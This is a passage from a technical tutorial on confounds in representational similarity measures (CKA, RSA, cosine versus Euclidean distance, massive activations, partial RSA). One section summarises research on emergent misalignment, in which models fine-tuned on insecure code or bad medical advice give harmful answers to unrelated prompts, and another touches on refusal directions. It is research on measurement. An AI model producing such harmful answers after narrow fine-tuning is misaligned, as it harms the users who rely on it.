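|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

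The GPT-2 row shows why both measurements are necessary. One coordinate contributed 76% of the average cosine, but deleting it left most of the variation between pairs intact. Its value is large and hardly changes from token to token, so it raises all the cosines by a similar amount. Two other coordinates had much more effect on which pairs were similar.

The result can also depend on whether the measure is cosine or Euclidean distance. In BERT's final layer, after the largest contributor to the cosine was deleted, the remaining coordinates explained only 21% of the variance in cosines, whereas deleting the coordinate with the highest variance still left 99% of the variance in Euclidean distances explained. In GPT-2's ninth layer, deletion affected Euclidean distance more. After three coordinates were deleted, the rest explained 0.2% of the variance in Euclidean distances, compared with 49%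 for cosines.

The dominant coordinates responded strongly to the first token of the text and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. A researcher could therefore accidentally create a dominant direction by taking some activations from first tokens or punctuation marks and others from ordinary words.

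One direction can dominate even when every coordinate has a low share. If the common direction has equal entries in all 768 coordinates, each contributes the same small amount. A rotation could align that direction with one coordinate axis without changing any cosine between the vectors. The cosine with the mean detects the direction whether it is spread across coordinates or concentrated in one.

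### Correlating distances with sums and differences

To test whether the radial coordinate shapes the distances, a researcher can build two covariates from it and correlate each distance matrix with both. For squared Euclidean distances, the sum-form covariate is n_i² + n_j² and the difference-form covariate is (n_i − n_j)², where n is the item's norm. For cosine distances, they are 2 − g_i − g_j and |g_i − g_j|, where g is the item's cosine with the mean. The difference in position on the first principal component is also worth trying as a covariate.

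| Sum form | Difference form | Likely arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Items differ in norm, or in how much of a common direction they contain |
| Low | High | Items lie along a line |
| High | High | A few items have extreme values, so the two forms are hard to tell apart |
| Low | Low | This coordinate does not organise the distances |

System X falls in the third row. Its squared distances correlate at 0.92 with both the sum form and the difference form, because item 4 is much longer than the others. In system Y, the correlations are 0.98 with the sum form and 0.69 with the difference form.

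These correlations can also be used to estimate how much agreement the radial coordinate alone would produce. If two matrices share only that coordinate, their correlation should be close to the product of three numbers: each matrix's correlation with its own covariate, and the correlation between the two covariates. X and Y have the same norms, so for the sum form the product is 0.92 × 0.98 × 1, or 0.90. The actual correlation is 0.86, so the radial coordinate alone can account for all the agreement.

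A distance matrix built from behaviour, such as similarity ratings, may not be derived from vectors. The researcher can still correlate it with covariates built from the model's norms, or from a property of the items that might affect both the norms and the behaviour, such as word frequency.

### A surrogate that keeps only the norms

A surrogate is an artificial data set that keeps one property of the real data and randomises the rest. To find out how much agreement the norms alone produce, a researcher makes a surrogate by keeping each item's norm and shuffling the directions among the items separately in each system, then recomputes the score. Repeating this about a thousand times gives a range of scores to compare with the real one.

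For X and Y, shuffling can pair the items in three ways in each system, which gives nine equally likely combinations. Across these, the correlation between squared distances ranges from 0.86 to 1 and averages 0.93. The real correlation is 0.86, the lowest value that these norms and directions can produce. It is therefore below the chance average when the baseline includes the shared norms, even though it looks like strong agreement.

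Drawing new random directions from the full space would exaggerate the effect of the norms, because real activations vary along far fewer directions than there are neurons. Shuffling avoids this because it keeps the real angles and changes only which items they belong to.

The surrogate has to match the measure. For Euclidean RSA and CKA, it should keep each item's distance from the mean and shuffle the directions around the mean. For cosine distance, which ignores norms, it should keep each item's cosine with the mean and shuffle the directions of the components perpendicular to the mean.

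If the real score is well above the surrogate scores, the systems have something in common besides the radial coordinate. If it falls within their range, the radial coordinate is enough to explain the score, though the systems may still be similar in other ways. Comparing the score with this range does not replace a significance test, which must account for the dependence between distances from the same item.

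In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used a related control. They gradually adjusted random data to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, and noted the similarity score at which the data captured each principal component of the recordings. When they replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variance along each component, the adjusted data captured the components at nearly the same scores. How a similarity score rises can therefore depend largely on how variance is distributed across components, whatever the data represent.

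### Massive activations and collapsed layers

Language models newer than those in *All Bark and No Bite* often have dominant coordinates too. Researchers call the most extreme cases *massive activations*. These are a few coordinates with values up to thousands of times the median, usually at the first token. They appear within the first few layers and stay almost constant through most of the network, according to earlier work reviewed in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026). Setting just the largest few to zero makes the model's performance collapse.

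Researchers disagree about whether models need these outliers. They might be a side effect of using one vector both as working space and to accumulate the answer. Vemula tested this by giving small language models two vectors per token. Each layer could write to and erase from one vector, but could only add to the other. The model computed its answer only from this second, protected vector. If the shared role caused the outliers, the protected vector should have had none.

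The outliers came back in the protected vector. In a standard model with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate was 28 times the median and was the top outlier in 92% of layers. In the protected vector of a model the same size, the largest coordinate was 7 times the median and was the top outlier in 58% of layers. It was also 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average over all tokens. When the model was penalised for writing to the protected vector too often, the share of layers rose to 96% and the first-token ratio to 4.7. A version with 160 million parameters showed a similar pattern.

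Vemula concludes that massive activations have a function. The evidence fits that view but does not settle it, because the models were small and the standard model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere. For similarity measures, the outlier's fall in size may matter more than its return. If one coordinate in a 1,000-coordinate vector is 28 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for 44% of the squared length. At 7 times, it accounts for less than 5%. An outlier can therefore persist in a model without dominating distances, so a researcher has to measure its contribution.

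Models also differ greatly in how many principal components account for most of their variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the components needed to explain fixed shares of the variance, from 50% to 95%, in various language models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number dropped sharply, and very few components accounted for even 95%. It rose again in the last layers. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number declined gradually.

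The collapse coincided with extreme activations. The largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The survey took its activations from the words under study, so it would miss outliers in Llama that occur only at a special start token. A comparison of Qwen with Llama on ordinary words may therefore match a layer where one or a few directions hold nearly all the variance with a layer where many directions contribute.

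A layer with few large components can still contain a lot of information. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small classifier could identify a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with 96% accuracy. A distance-based comparison of that layer could miss the information the classifier used, because distances give little weight to directions with low variance.

### Why CKA is especially exposed

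All distance-based measures give more weight to directions with more variance, but CKA does so more strongly than some alternatives. Cloos's team compared it with the normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which combines the same tables in a different way:

$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\sqrt{\|XX^\top\|_*\,\|YY^\top\|_*}}$$

The symbol ‖·‖_* stands for the sum of a table's singular values, which measure its strength along each main direction. The norm in CKA squares these values before adding them, so the large ones count for more.

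To see the effect, take a data set and replace its positions on one principal component, k, with random noise of the same variance. Every other component still matches the original perfectly. Each of them adds its variance λ to the numerator of NBS, but λ² to that of CKA, while the noise adds almost nothing if there are many items. The similarity between the original and the altered data is then approximately

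$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The loss is quadratic in the component's variance for CKA and linear for NBS. For a data set with one component of variance 10 and nine of variance 1, the formulas give these values, with the last row extending them to several components:

| Components replaced with noise | CKA | NBS |
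|---|---|---|
| The large one | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| One small one | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| All nine small ones | 0.92 | 0.53 |

Destroying nine of the ten components still leaves a CKA that most researchers would call high. Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas by replacing one component at a time in five sets of recordings from monkeys. The measured scores matched the predictions well.

Their optimisation experiments show a possible consequence of this, using recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. When the team optimised random data to resemble these recordings, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder was still worse at identifying the relevant feature from the optimised data than from the recordings. They also optimised two measures at once on these recordings to see which combinations of scores were possible. Data with a high score on angular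 Procrustes, a measure derived from NBS, always had a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could score much lower on angular Procrustes. The team acknowledges that the results of such experiments depend on the optimisation method as well as the measure.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment, reported in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. They also trained a classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews.

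CKA reached the threshold only after 97% of the components were removed, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining gap, reached its threshold with about 85% of the components removed, when accuracy was 70%. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching directions and depends less on their variance, reached its threshold with about 55% removed, when accuracy was 75%.

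Projection-weighted canonical correlation was the most sensitive measure but not the best overall. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT with different starting points than between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. CKA and Procrustes did better on that test. A measure that gives small components more weight also gives more weight to differences that may not matter, so replacing CKA with such a measure removes one weakness but adds another. Comparing CKA with Procrustes on the same data is still useful, because a high CKA score with a much lower Procrustes score suggests that the agreement is mainly in the largest components.

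## Removing the direction from the activation vectors

If the checks suggest that one number per item dominates, a researcher can remove it from the activation vectors before computing distances. The table lists six common ways to do this. In it, x_i is the vector of item i, x_ij is its entry for coordinate j, μ is the mean vector over items, σ_j is the standard deviation of coordinate j, and u and u_k are unit vectors.

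| Operation | New vector | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit normalisation | x_i / ‖x_i‖ | Differences in norm | Each item's share of a common direction |
| Centring | x_i − μ | The average activation | Differences in the amount of a common direction |
| Standardising each coordinate | (x_ij − μ_j) / σ_j | Differences between coordinates in mean and spread | A common direction that runs across many coordinates |
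| Projecting out an anchor | x_i − (x_i·u)u | Everything along u | The norm of the remainder, and any other common direction |
| Deleting the top D principal components | x_i − μ − Σ_k [(x_i − μ)·u_k]u_k | The mean and the D directions with most variance | Differences in norm along the other directions |
| Dropping outlier coordinates | x_i with the chosen entries set to 0 | Those coordinates | A common direction in the other coordinates |

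### How each operation fails

Unit normalisation works well on X and Y, the four-item systems with the same norms and conflicting directions. The correlation between their squared distances falls from 0.86 to −0.50. Linear CKA falls only from 0.89 to 0.64, because the diagonal entries remain positive in both systems, so a researcher who normalises also needs debiased CKA, which gives −0.50. Normalisation has a drawback when norms differ widely, because it gives short vectors the same weight as long ones even though their directions are less reliable. If noise adds a perpendicular component of length 1, the cosine between the noisy vector and its true direction is 0.995 for a vector of original length 10, but only 0.71 for one of length 1.

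Centring matters mainly for cosine distance, since it doesn't change Euclidean distances and linear CKA already includes it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) compared speech recordings using the embeddings of an emotion classifier. Two unrelated recordings had a raw cosine of 0.713, and all the meaningful differences lay above that value, so Kuli centred the embeddings first. But centred vectors sum to zero, so some of the cosines between them must be negative. If n centred vectors have equal lengths, these cosines average exactly −1/(n − 1), which is −0.33 for four items. A negative cosine after centring is therefore weak evidence that two items are opposites.

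Standardising centres the vectors and also gives every coordinate the same variance. *All Bark and No Bite* tested three remedies for dominant coordinates: standardising, deleting the top principal components, and replacing each vector's entries with their ranks, so that a huge entry counts only as the highest rank. These corrections brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity, which showed that late layers had kept information about meaning that the dominant coordinates had obscured.

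The effect of standardising depends on the model and the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked cosine similarities before and after standardising, for five models and four sets of English and Portuguese sentences. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.86 in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and sentence set. The exception was LLaMA2 on neutral English sentences, where it was 0.65.

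Standardising fails when the common direction does not lie along one coordinate. If that direction has equal entries everywhere, it adds the same variance to every coordinate, and dividing by the standard deviations does not change its relative size. When the direction does lie along one coordinate, standardising only reduces its weight. For example, the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1) have their common direction along the first coordinate, which has 95% of the variance. Standardising cuts this to 25%, and the cosine between the first and third items moves from −0.98 after centring to −0.67. Three equally dissimilar items would have a cosine of −0.50. Standardising can also amplify noise, because it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

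Projecting out an anchor, such as the mean activation or the direction of a default persona, removes the common direction completely if the vector is right. If the estimated vector has cosine c with the true direction, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the common component remains in each item, which is 14% at a cosine of 0.99 and 31% at 0.95. Tuomi found cosines of 0.76 to 0.84 between the mean directions for prose and for code, so projecting the prose mean out of code activations would leave 54% to 65% of the code mean.

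Deleting principal components removes directions without having to specify them in advance. Mu and Viswanath (2017) introduced the method for word vectors in *All-but-the-Top*. They found that the mean vector had between a sixth and a half of the average word vector's norm, and that a few components dominated what was left after centring. The top two were visibly related to word frequency, which matters little for meaning but could easily affect two systems in the same way. The method subtracts the mean, computes the principal components, and deletes the first D, where D is, as a rule of thumb, about one hundredth of the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, they deleted three components from Word2Vec and two from GloVe.

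The evaluation used seven sets of word pairs with human similarity ratings. Rank correlation with the ratings rose by an average of 0.017 across 14 comparisons, with gains in 13 of them. With GloVe vectors, it rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words but fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on one small set. These gains support deletion for word similarity with these vectors, but they don't show that the top component is a nuisance in every network or task.

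An implementation that follows the printed algorithm computes each word's position on a component from the uncentred vector, which puts the constant vector −(u_k·μ)u_k back into every word vector. This changes the cosines between words but not the Euclidean distances. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) restates the step with centred vectors, which avoids the problem.

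Deleting components works poorly against the norm version of the confound. Removing the first component, which mostly follows item 4, from both X and Y lowers their CKA only from 0.89 to 0.82. Afterward, item 4 lies almost at the mean, and item 3, the next longest, has the largest diagonal entry in both systems. Deleting more components would mostly remove more individual items.

Dropping coordinates is the simplest option when a few entries are far larger than the rest. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of a larger one, Qwen3-4B. Before this training, the middle layers of the two models had a CKA of about 0.98 to 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on a mathematics test and the large one 82.9%. In both models, the largest coordinate was on average around 50 times the median.

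The researchers then masked the largest 1% of coordinates, 20 in the small model and 25 in the large one. They used a linear map to match the two models' widths, and masking lowered the cosine between mapped activations from 0.88 to 0.29. Most of the apparent alignment had come from those few coordinates. But masking the same coordinates in the training objective lowered the trained model's accuracy from 11.3% to 5.6%, so coordinates that distort a similarity score may still be useful to the network. Each figure comes from a single training run.

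Two other models in the study, one derived from the other, shared 93% of their largest coordinates. Related models can therefore look similar because they inherited the same outliers. Unrelated models need separate lists of outlier coordinates, since coordinate 7 in one network does not correspond to coordinate 7 in another.

### The order of operations

The order of operations can change the result, because each operation changes the vectors the next one acts on. The three vectors from the standardising example show this. A successful correction should make them equally dissimilar.

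| Procedure | Lengths of the three vectors | Cosine between items 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41, 5.10, 10.05 | 0.98 |
| Centre | 4.41, 0.88, 4.74 | −0.45 |
| Centre, then normalise | 1, 1, 1 | −0.45 |
| Normalise, then centre | 0.51, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Project out the first coordinate, then normalise | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Normalise, then project out the first coordinate | 0.71, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 |

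Centring changes the norms because it moves the anchor to the mean. The second item has a middling norm before centring and by far the smallest after it, and the two sets of norms correlate at only 0.16. A researcher who reports that norms do or don't explain a result therefore has to say which point the norms are measured from.

The sign of the cosine between items 2 and 3 depends on whether the vectors are centred or normalised first. Centring first puts the two items on opposite sides of the mean in the first coordinate. Normalising first makes their first coordinates almost equal (0.98 and 0.995), so their shared difference from item 1 dominates. Neither order recovers the equal dissimilarity.

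The last two rows give the same cosines but different Euclidean distances. If normalisation comes before projection, an item with cosine g to the common direction has a remainder of length √(1 − g²). Items with different amounts of the common direction therefore still differ in norm, which will affect Euclidean RSA and CKA. Removing the common direction first and then normalising the remainder is safer.

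### When two distances from the same anchor disagree

The choice between cosine and Euclidean distance can reverse a finding. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions would draw harmful answers afterward.

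They took 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and recorded the original model's activation at the last token of each. They also averaged its activations over the prompts in the fine-tuning data to get a centroid, and used each prompt's cosine distance from this centroid as the predictor. After fine-tuning, the model answered the prompts, and another language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of at most 20, and correlated distance with the average rating per bin.

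The Spearman correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, meaning that prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Distance predicts a single answer less well than −0.73 suggests, because binning averages out noise and the researchers chose the best layer for each combination. However, they found the negative relationship across many layers.

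The predictor is a radial coordinate with the training centroid as its anchor, so the result depends on how one measures distance. For Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on insecure code, Euclidean distance correlated positively with harmfulness, while cosine distance correlated negatively. Gemma's activations at that layer had an average norm of about 62,000, with a wide spread, while their cosines lay between 0.95 and 0.99. Across bins, the norm correlated at +0.99 with Euclidean distance and at +0.75 with harmfulness. Euclidean distance was almost a measure of norm, so it correlated positively with harmfulness as the norm did.

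This can happen because, by the norm-angle identity, a large difference in norm can outweigh a difference in angle. For example, if a centroid has norm 50,000, a prompt with norm 90,000 and a cosine of 0.99 to the centroid is about 41,100 away. A prompt with norm 55,000 and a cosine of 0.95 is about 17,300 away. The first prompt is much closer in direction but more than twice as far away.

The identity may also explain why the correlation between norm and Euclidean distance was −0.89 instead of +0.99 when the team fine-tuned Gemma on bad medical advice. For a prompt vector with norm n at a fixed angle θ to a centroid with norm c, the squared distance changes with n at the rate 2(n − c cos θ). Distance therefore increases with norm when n is above c cos θ and decreases when n is below it. The change in sign would be expected if most prompt vectors were shorter than the medical centroid and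 longer than the code centroid.

Norm still correlated positively with harmfulness in the medical model, so Euclidean distance correlated negatively, as the hypothesis predicts. But this agreement is probably largely due to the norms too. A Euclidean result with the expected sign doesn't independently support a cosine result unless the norms have been ruled out as the cause.

Cosines of 0.95 to 0.99 suggest that the prompt activations and the centroid share a large component, so a common direction may still affect the cosine result. Subtracting the mean activation for neutral prompts from both and recomputing the cosines would show whether the prediction depends on that direction.

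The open-endedness of the prompts could also account for part of the correlation. Li and colleagues rated how much freedom each prompt gave the respondent, since a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request for a translation. More open-ended prompts lay closer to the medical, financial and sports datasets, which all consist of people asking for advice. Eight of the 12 combinations used these datasets. Open-endedness was not strongly related to closeness to the insecure code dataset, so it cannot explain the result there.

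A single distance also missed changes that a direction could detect. When the researchers paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to the end, correlations between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. They then subtracted the training centroid and fitted a direction to predict harmfulness from the centred activations. Positions along this direction correlated with harmfulness at 0.33 to 0.75.

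### Fine-tuned models that move the same way

As derived earlier, subtracting the same baseline from every item can create positive cosines between unrelated items, so the choice of baseline is itself a control.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned to show a different trait, such as honesty or a drive to acquire resources. For each copy, they computed the average shift in layer-31 activations from the original model across 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between these shifts were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that tended to change in opposite directions in the models' behaviour. The team traced this largely to a drift axis, a direction in which all the fine-tuned copies had moved.

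They put the axis at 52% of each shift's norm, without specifying whether they meant length or squared length. The difference is considerable:

| Meaning of 52% | Average cosine with the axis | Implied average cosine between shifts | Length left after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of length | 0.52 | About 0.24 | 85% |
| Share of squared length | 0.72 | About 0.50 | 69% |

The axis used for these values is the mean of the 24 shifts, after each is scaled to length one. "Norm" usually means length, which favours the first row, but the reported range of cosines is compatible with either row.

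After projecting out the axis, the researchers checked whether behaviourally opposite traits now pointed in opposite directions, a pattern the positive cosines could have concealed. These pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). Random pairs are a better baseline than zero because removing the mean of 24 vectors pushes the average cosine slightly below zero, to −0.04 if the remainders have equal lengths. Of six groups of traits found in behaviour, only one, related to empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

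Part of the drift may come from subtracting the same original activations every time, but fine-tuning also seems to move models in a common way. In later experiments with other models, Hunter and colleagues measured changes in behaviour and found that the average effect of training on other traits predicted the side effects of a new fine-tune, with a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Copies trained on data with no target trait changed in a partly similar way, with a correlation of 0.46.

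A matching control for activations would be to fine-tune several copies of the model on neutral data and use their average activations as the baseline. This would remove the effects common to all fine-tuning and keep those specific to the trait. Every trait vector would share the noise in this baseline, so the noise must be small. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, a baseline from three neutral copies would still give unrelated vectors a cosine of 0.25.

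### Separate data for each side of the comparison

Researchers can also deal with shared noise by estimating the two vectors in each comparison, including their baselines, from different data. Errors in one baseline then should not correlate with errors in the other. To do this without computing a new baseline for every item, they can split the data in half, compute every vector in each half, and compare vectors only across halves.

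Kuli did this in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. To get a direction for each of four emotions, Kuli averaged the model's activations over 800 recordings by ten speakers and subtracted the average for neutral recordings. At layer 24, the angry and happy directions had a cosine of 0.69. When Kuli instead compared directions built from five speakers with directions built from the other five, the cosines between different emotions fell by about a third.

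Kuli attributes the fall to speaker identity, since the original directions came from the same voices. The split could also have lowered the cosines because the directions no longer shared a neutral baseline and each came from fewer recordings. Comparing an emotion's direction with itself across speakers gives a standard for judging the new cosines between emotions. Angry had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happy had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sad was much more distinct, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than to any other emotion. Using separate speakers lowered all the values, but angry, happy and surprise still shared most of their direction.

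Activations from individual recordings still distinguished angry, happy and surprised speech, even though the averages for these emotions overlapped. A classifier at the same layer separated the three with 68% accuracy on speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 33% for guessing.

Projecting out the shared direction changed the cosine between angry and happy from +0.69 to −0.56. Much of this apparent opposition follows from the arithmetic. Kuli used the first singular vector of the four emotion directions as the shared direction, so the remainders must sum to zero when each is weighted by its original direction's cosine with the shared one. Those cosines were 0.89 to 0.94 for angry, happy and surprise, and 0.245 in absolute value for sad. Given these values, the remainders for angry, happy and surprise must have an average cosine of about −0.4 with each other.

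Kuli also added the directions to Moshi's activations to change how Moshi spoke. Removing half of the shared component raised the probability an emotion classifier assigned to angry speech from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it lowered the probability to 0.02. The shared component had made angry and happy harder to tell apart, but steering towards anger did not work without it.

### Matching the format of the prompts

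A baseline can differ from the items in ways unrelated to the question being studied. Developers usually turn a base language model into a chat model by further training, and the chat model takes its input in a *chat template*, a fixed format that marks who is speaking. Researchers often run the chat model with the template and the base model on plain text, then subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference then includes the effects of both training and formatting.

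Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, separated the two for three pairs of models. Let A be the chat model's activations and B the base model's. The protocol compares four tables of differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
M_{\text{naive}}&=A(\text{chat})-B(\text{plain})\\
M_{\text{template}}&=A(\text{chat})-B(\text{chat})\\
M_{\text{within}}&=A(\text{chat})-A(\text{plain})\\
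M_{\text{DiD}}&=M_{\text{template}}(\text{harmful})-\overline{M_{\text{template}}(\text{benign})}
\end{aligned}$$

The first three use the same prompts in both terms. The third measures what the template does to the chat model by itself. The last is a difference of differences. It subtracts the average change that training produced on benign requests from the change it produced on each harmful one, so any shift common to both kinds of prompt cancels.

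Nakamura used 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts and measured two things. The *effective rank* is the number of singular components that together account for 95% of the table's squared size. The second measure is the cosine between the table's top component and the *refusal direction*, the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and benign prompts. These are the averages over layers, with ranks rounded to whole components:

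| Model | Rank: naive | Rank: matched template | Rank: difference of differences | Cosine: naive | Cosine: matched template | Cosine: difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The naive comparison inflated the effective rank to 2.0–3.9 times its value with the matched template. But matching the template hardly changed the top component, because a shift common to harmful and benign prompts still dominated it. Subtracting the benign average removed this shift and moved the top component much closer to the refusal direction.

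The low ranks with a matched template came mostly from one average shift. When Nakamura centred those tables, the effective rank rose from 12–17 to 76–80. A low rank in uncentred differences may therefore mean only that every item moved in a common direction, while the variation between items has many dimensions.

The cosine improves partly because the two vectors being compared contain the same chat-model averages, including any noise in them. The average column of the difference of differences equals the refusal direction minus the corresponding harmful–benign difference in the base model. Computing the refusal direction from a separate set of prompts would remove the shared noise.

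The difference of differences subtracts one constant vector from every harmful prompt's shift, so it changes cosine distances between the shifts but has no effect on Euclidean RSA or linear CKA. Template matching can affect all three, because the format may move each prompt by a different amount.

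## Removing the direction from the distance matrices

Correcting the activation vectors is not always possible. Similarity ratings come as a matrix without underlying vectors, and a published comparison may include only its distance matrices. An analyst can instead work out how much of each distance the radial coordinate predicts, subtract that amount, and correlate what remains.

### Why one correction per matrix cannot work

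A simpler approach, when one system's distances look compressed or inflated, is to shift and rescale its whole matrix to match the other. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* started with this approach. The study compared twelve language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from six families, each in a base and a chat version. The models read short passages about 21 emotions. For each emotion, the study averaged the activations at the last token, subtracted the mean over all 21 emotions, and computed the cosines between the resulting vectors.

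In five of the families, the matrices of different chat models had Spearman correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with the other eleven models at only 0.17 to 0.25. Its activations were also extremely crowded, with an average cosine of 0.997 between unrelated neutral sentences. To correct for the crowding, the study first tried

$$D'=\frac{D-(1-a)}{s}$$

where a is that average cosine for the model and s is the standard deviation of the entries in its matrix. The correlations did not change at all, and they could not have. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the distances, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. Pearson's also stays the same, because the covariance and the product of the standard deviations shrink or grow by the same factor.

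The study lists three kinds of correction that could change the result: a non-linear transformation of the distances, a change to the vectors before measuring distances, or a transformation that uses both matrices together. However, a non-linear transformation that preserves the order of the distances does not change Spearman's correlation. The study settled for reporting the average cosine next to each score and treating scores as unreliable when the average cosine exceeds about 0.95.

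The paper interprets Gemma's low correlations as noise, but a dominant direction could also explain them. The entries of Gemma's matrix had a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with less than 0.13 in the five other families. When one direction dominates centred vectors, it pushes their cosines towards +1 and −1, which widens the spread. Deleting the top principal component from the vectors would help distinguish the two explanations.

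### Partial RSA step by step

A useful correction has to subtract different amounts from different pairs. Partial RSA does this with a regression. The researcher builds a covariate matrix A from the radial coordinate, with one entry per pair of items, and fits

$$d_X(i,j)=\beta_0+\beta_1A_X(i,j)+e_X(i,j)$$

The residual e_X is the part of the distance that the covariate does not predict. The researcher computes residuals for system Y in the same way and correlates the two sets.

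The four-item systems X and Y, which have the same norms but conflicting directions, illustrate each step. The covariate A is the sum of squared norms, n_i² + n_j². The fitted line is 3.7 + 0.78A for X and −0.8 + 0.94A for Y.

| Pair | Covariate | Squared distance, X | Residual, X | Squared distance, Y | Residual, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 3 | −4.6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1–3 | 17 | 17 | 0.1 | 13 | −2.2 |
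| 1–4 | 65 | 65 | 10.6 | 65 | 4.7 |
| 2–3 | 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2–4 | 68 | 68 | 11.3 | 52 | −11.1 |
| 3–4 | 80 | 48 | −18.1 | 80 | 5.6 |

The squared distances correlate at +0.86 and the residuals at −0.54. Most of the negative correlation comes from the pairs 2–4 and 3–4, where the two systems differ in direction and the vectors are long.

The size of the remaining correlation depends on the coefficient given to the sum of squared norms. By the law of cosines, this coefficient is exactly 1 in the squared distance, but the fitted value for X was 0.78 because items 3 and 4, which have the largest sum, also happen to be close in direction. A regression attributes to the covariate everything that correlates with it, including real agreement or disagreement about direction. If the researcher subtracts the sums with a coefficient of 1 instead, the remainders correlate at −0.27.

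To match a Spearman RSA, the researcher can convert the distances and the covariate to ranks before the regression, as Leutenegger does. This gives a correlation of −0.05 for X and Y. The rank version is less exact because the law of cosines applies to squared distances, not their ranks. No positive correlation remains in any of the three versions, but six pairs are too few for the exact values to mean much.

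For plain Euclidean distances, the covariate should be the square root of the sum.

### One side, both sides and several covariates

Correcting only one system also removes the agreement. The correlation between one system's residuals and the other's original distances is −0.11 when only X is residualised and −0.22 when only Y is. X's residuals have no linear relation to the covariate, so the covariate cannot make them agree with Y. But Y's original distances still contain all the variation due to the norms, which dilutes any remaining relation. Here, one-sided correction therefore gives a correlation with the same sign as two-sided correction but closer to zero. One-sided correction is suitable for testing how well something predicts one system's uncorrected distances.

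When both systems share one covariate, the correlation between the residuals is the ordinary partial correlation:

$$r_{XY\cdot A}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XA}\,r_{YA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XA}^2)(1-r_{YA}^2)}}$$

In the example this is (0.856 − 0.917 × 0.980) divided by 0.079, or −0.54. A shared covariate is appropriate when the suspected cause is a property of the items, such as word frequency or image brightness. It is also the only choice when one of the matrices comes from behaviour. But if each system has its own norms, each needs its own covariate. Using X's norms for both would leave norm variation specific to Y in Y's distances, which adds noise to the comparison.

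Controlling for a shared covariate removes a confound only as well as the researcher can measure that confound. Suppose two matrices agree only because each correlates at 0.9 with the same underlying quantity, so they correlate with each other at 0.81. If the researcher's measure of that quantity also correlates with it at 0.9, the partial correlation is still 0.45. A positive partial correlation may therefore mean only that the covariate measured the confound poorly.

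Several covariates can enter one multiple regression:

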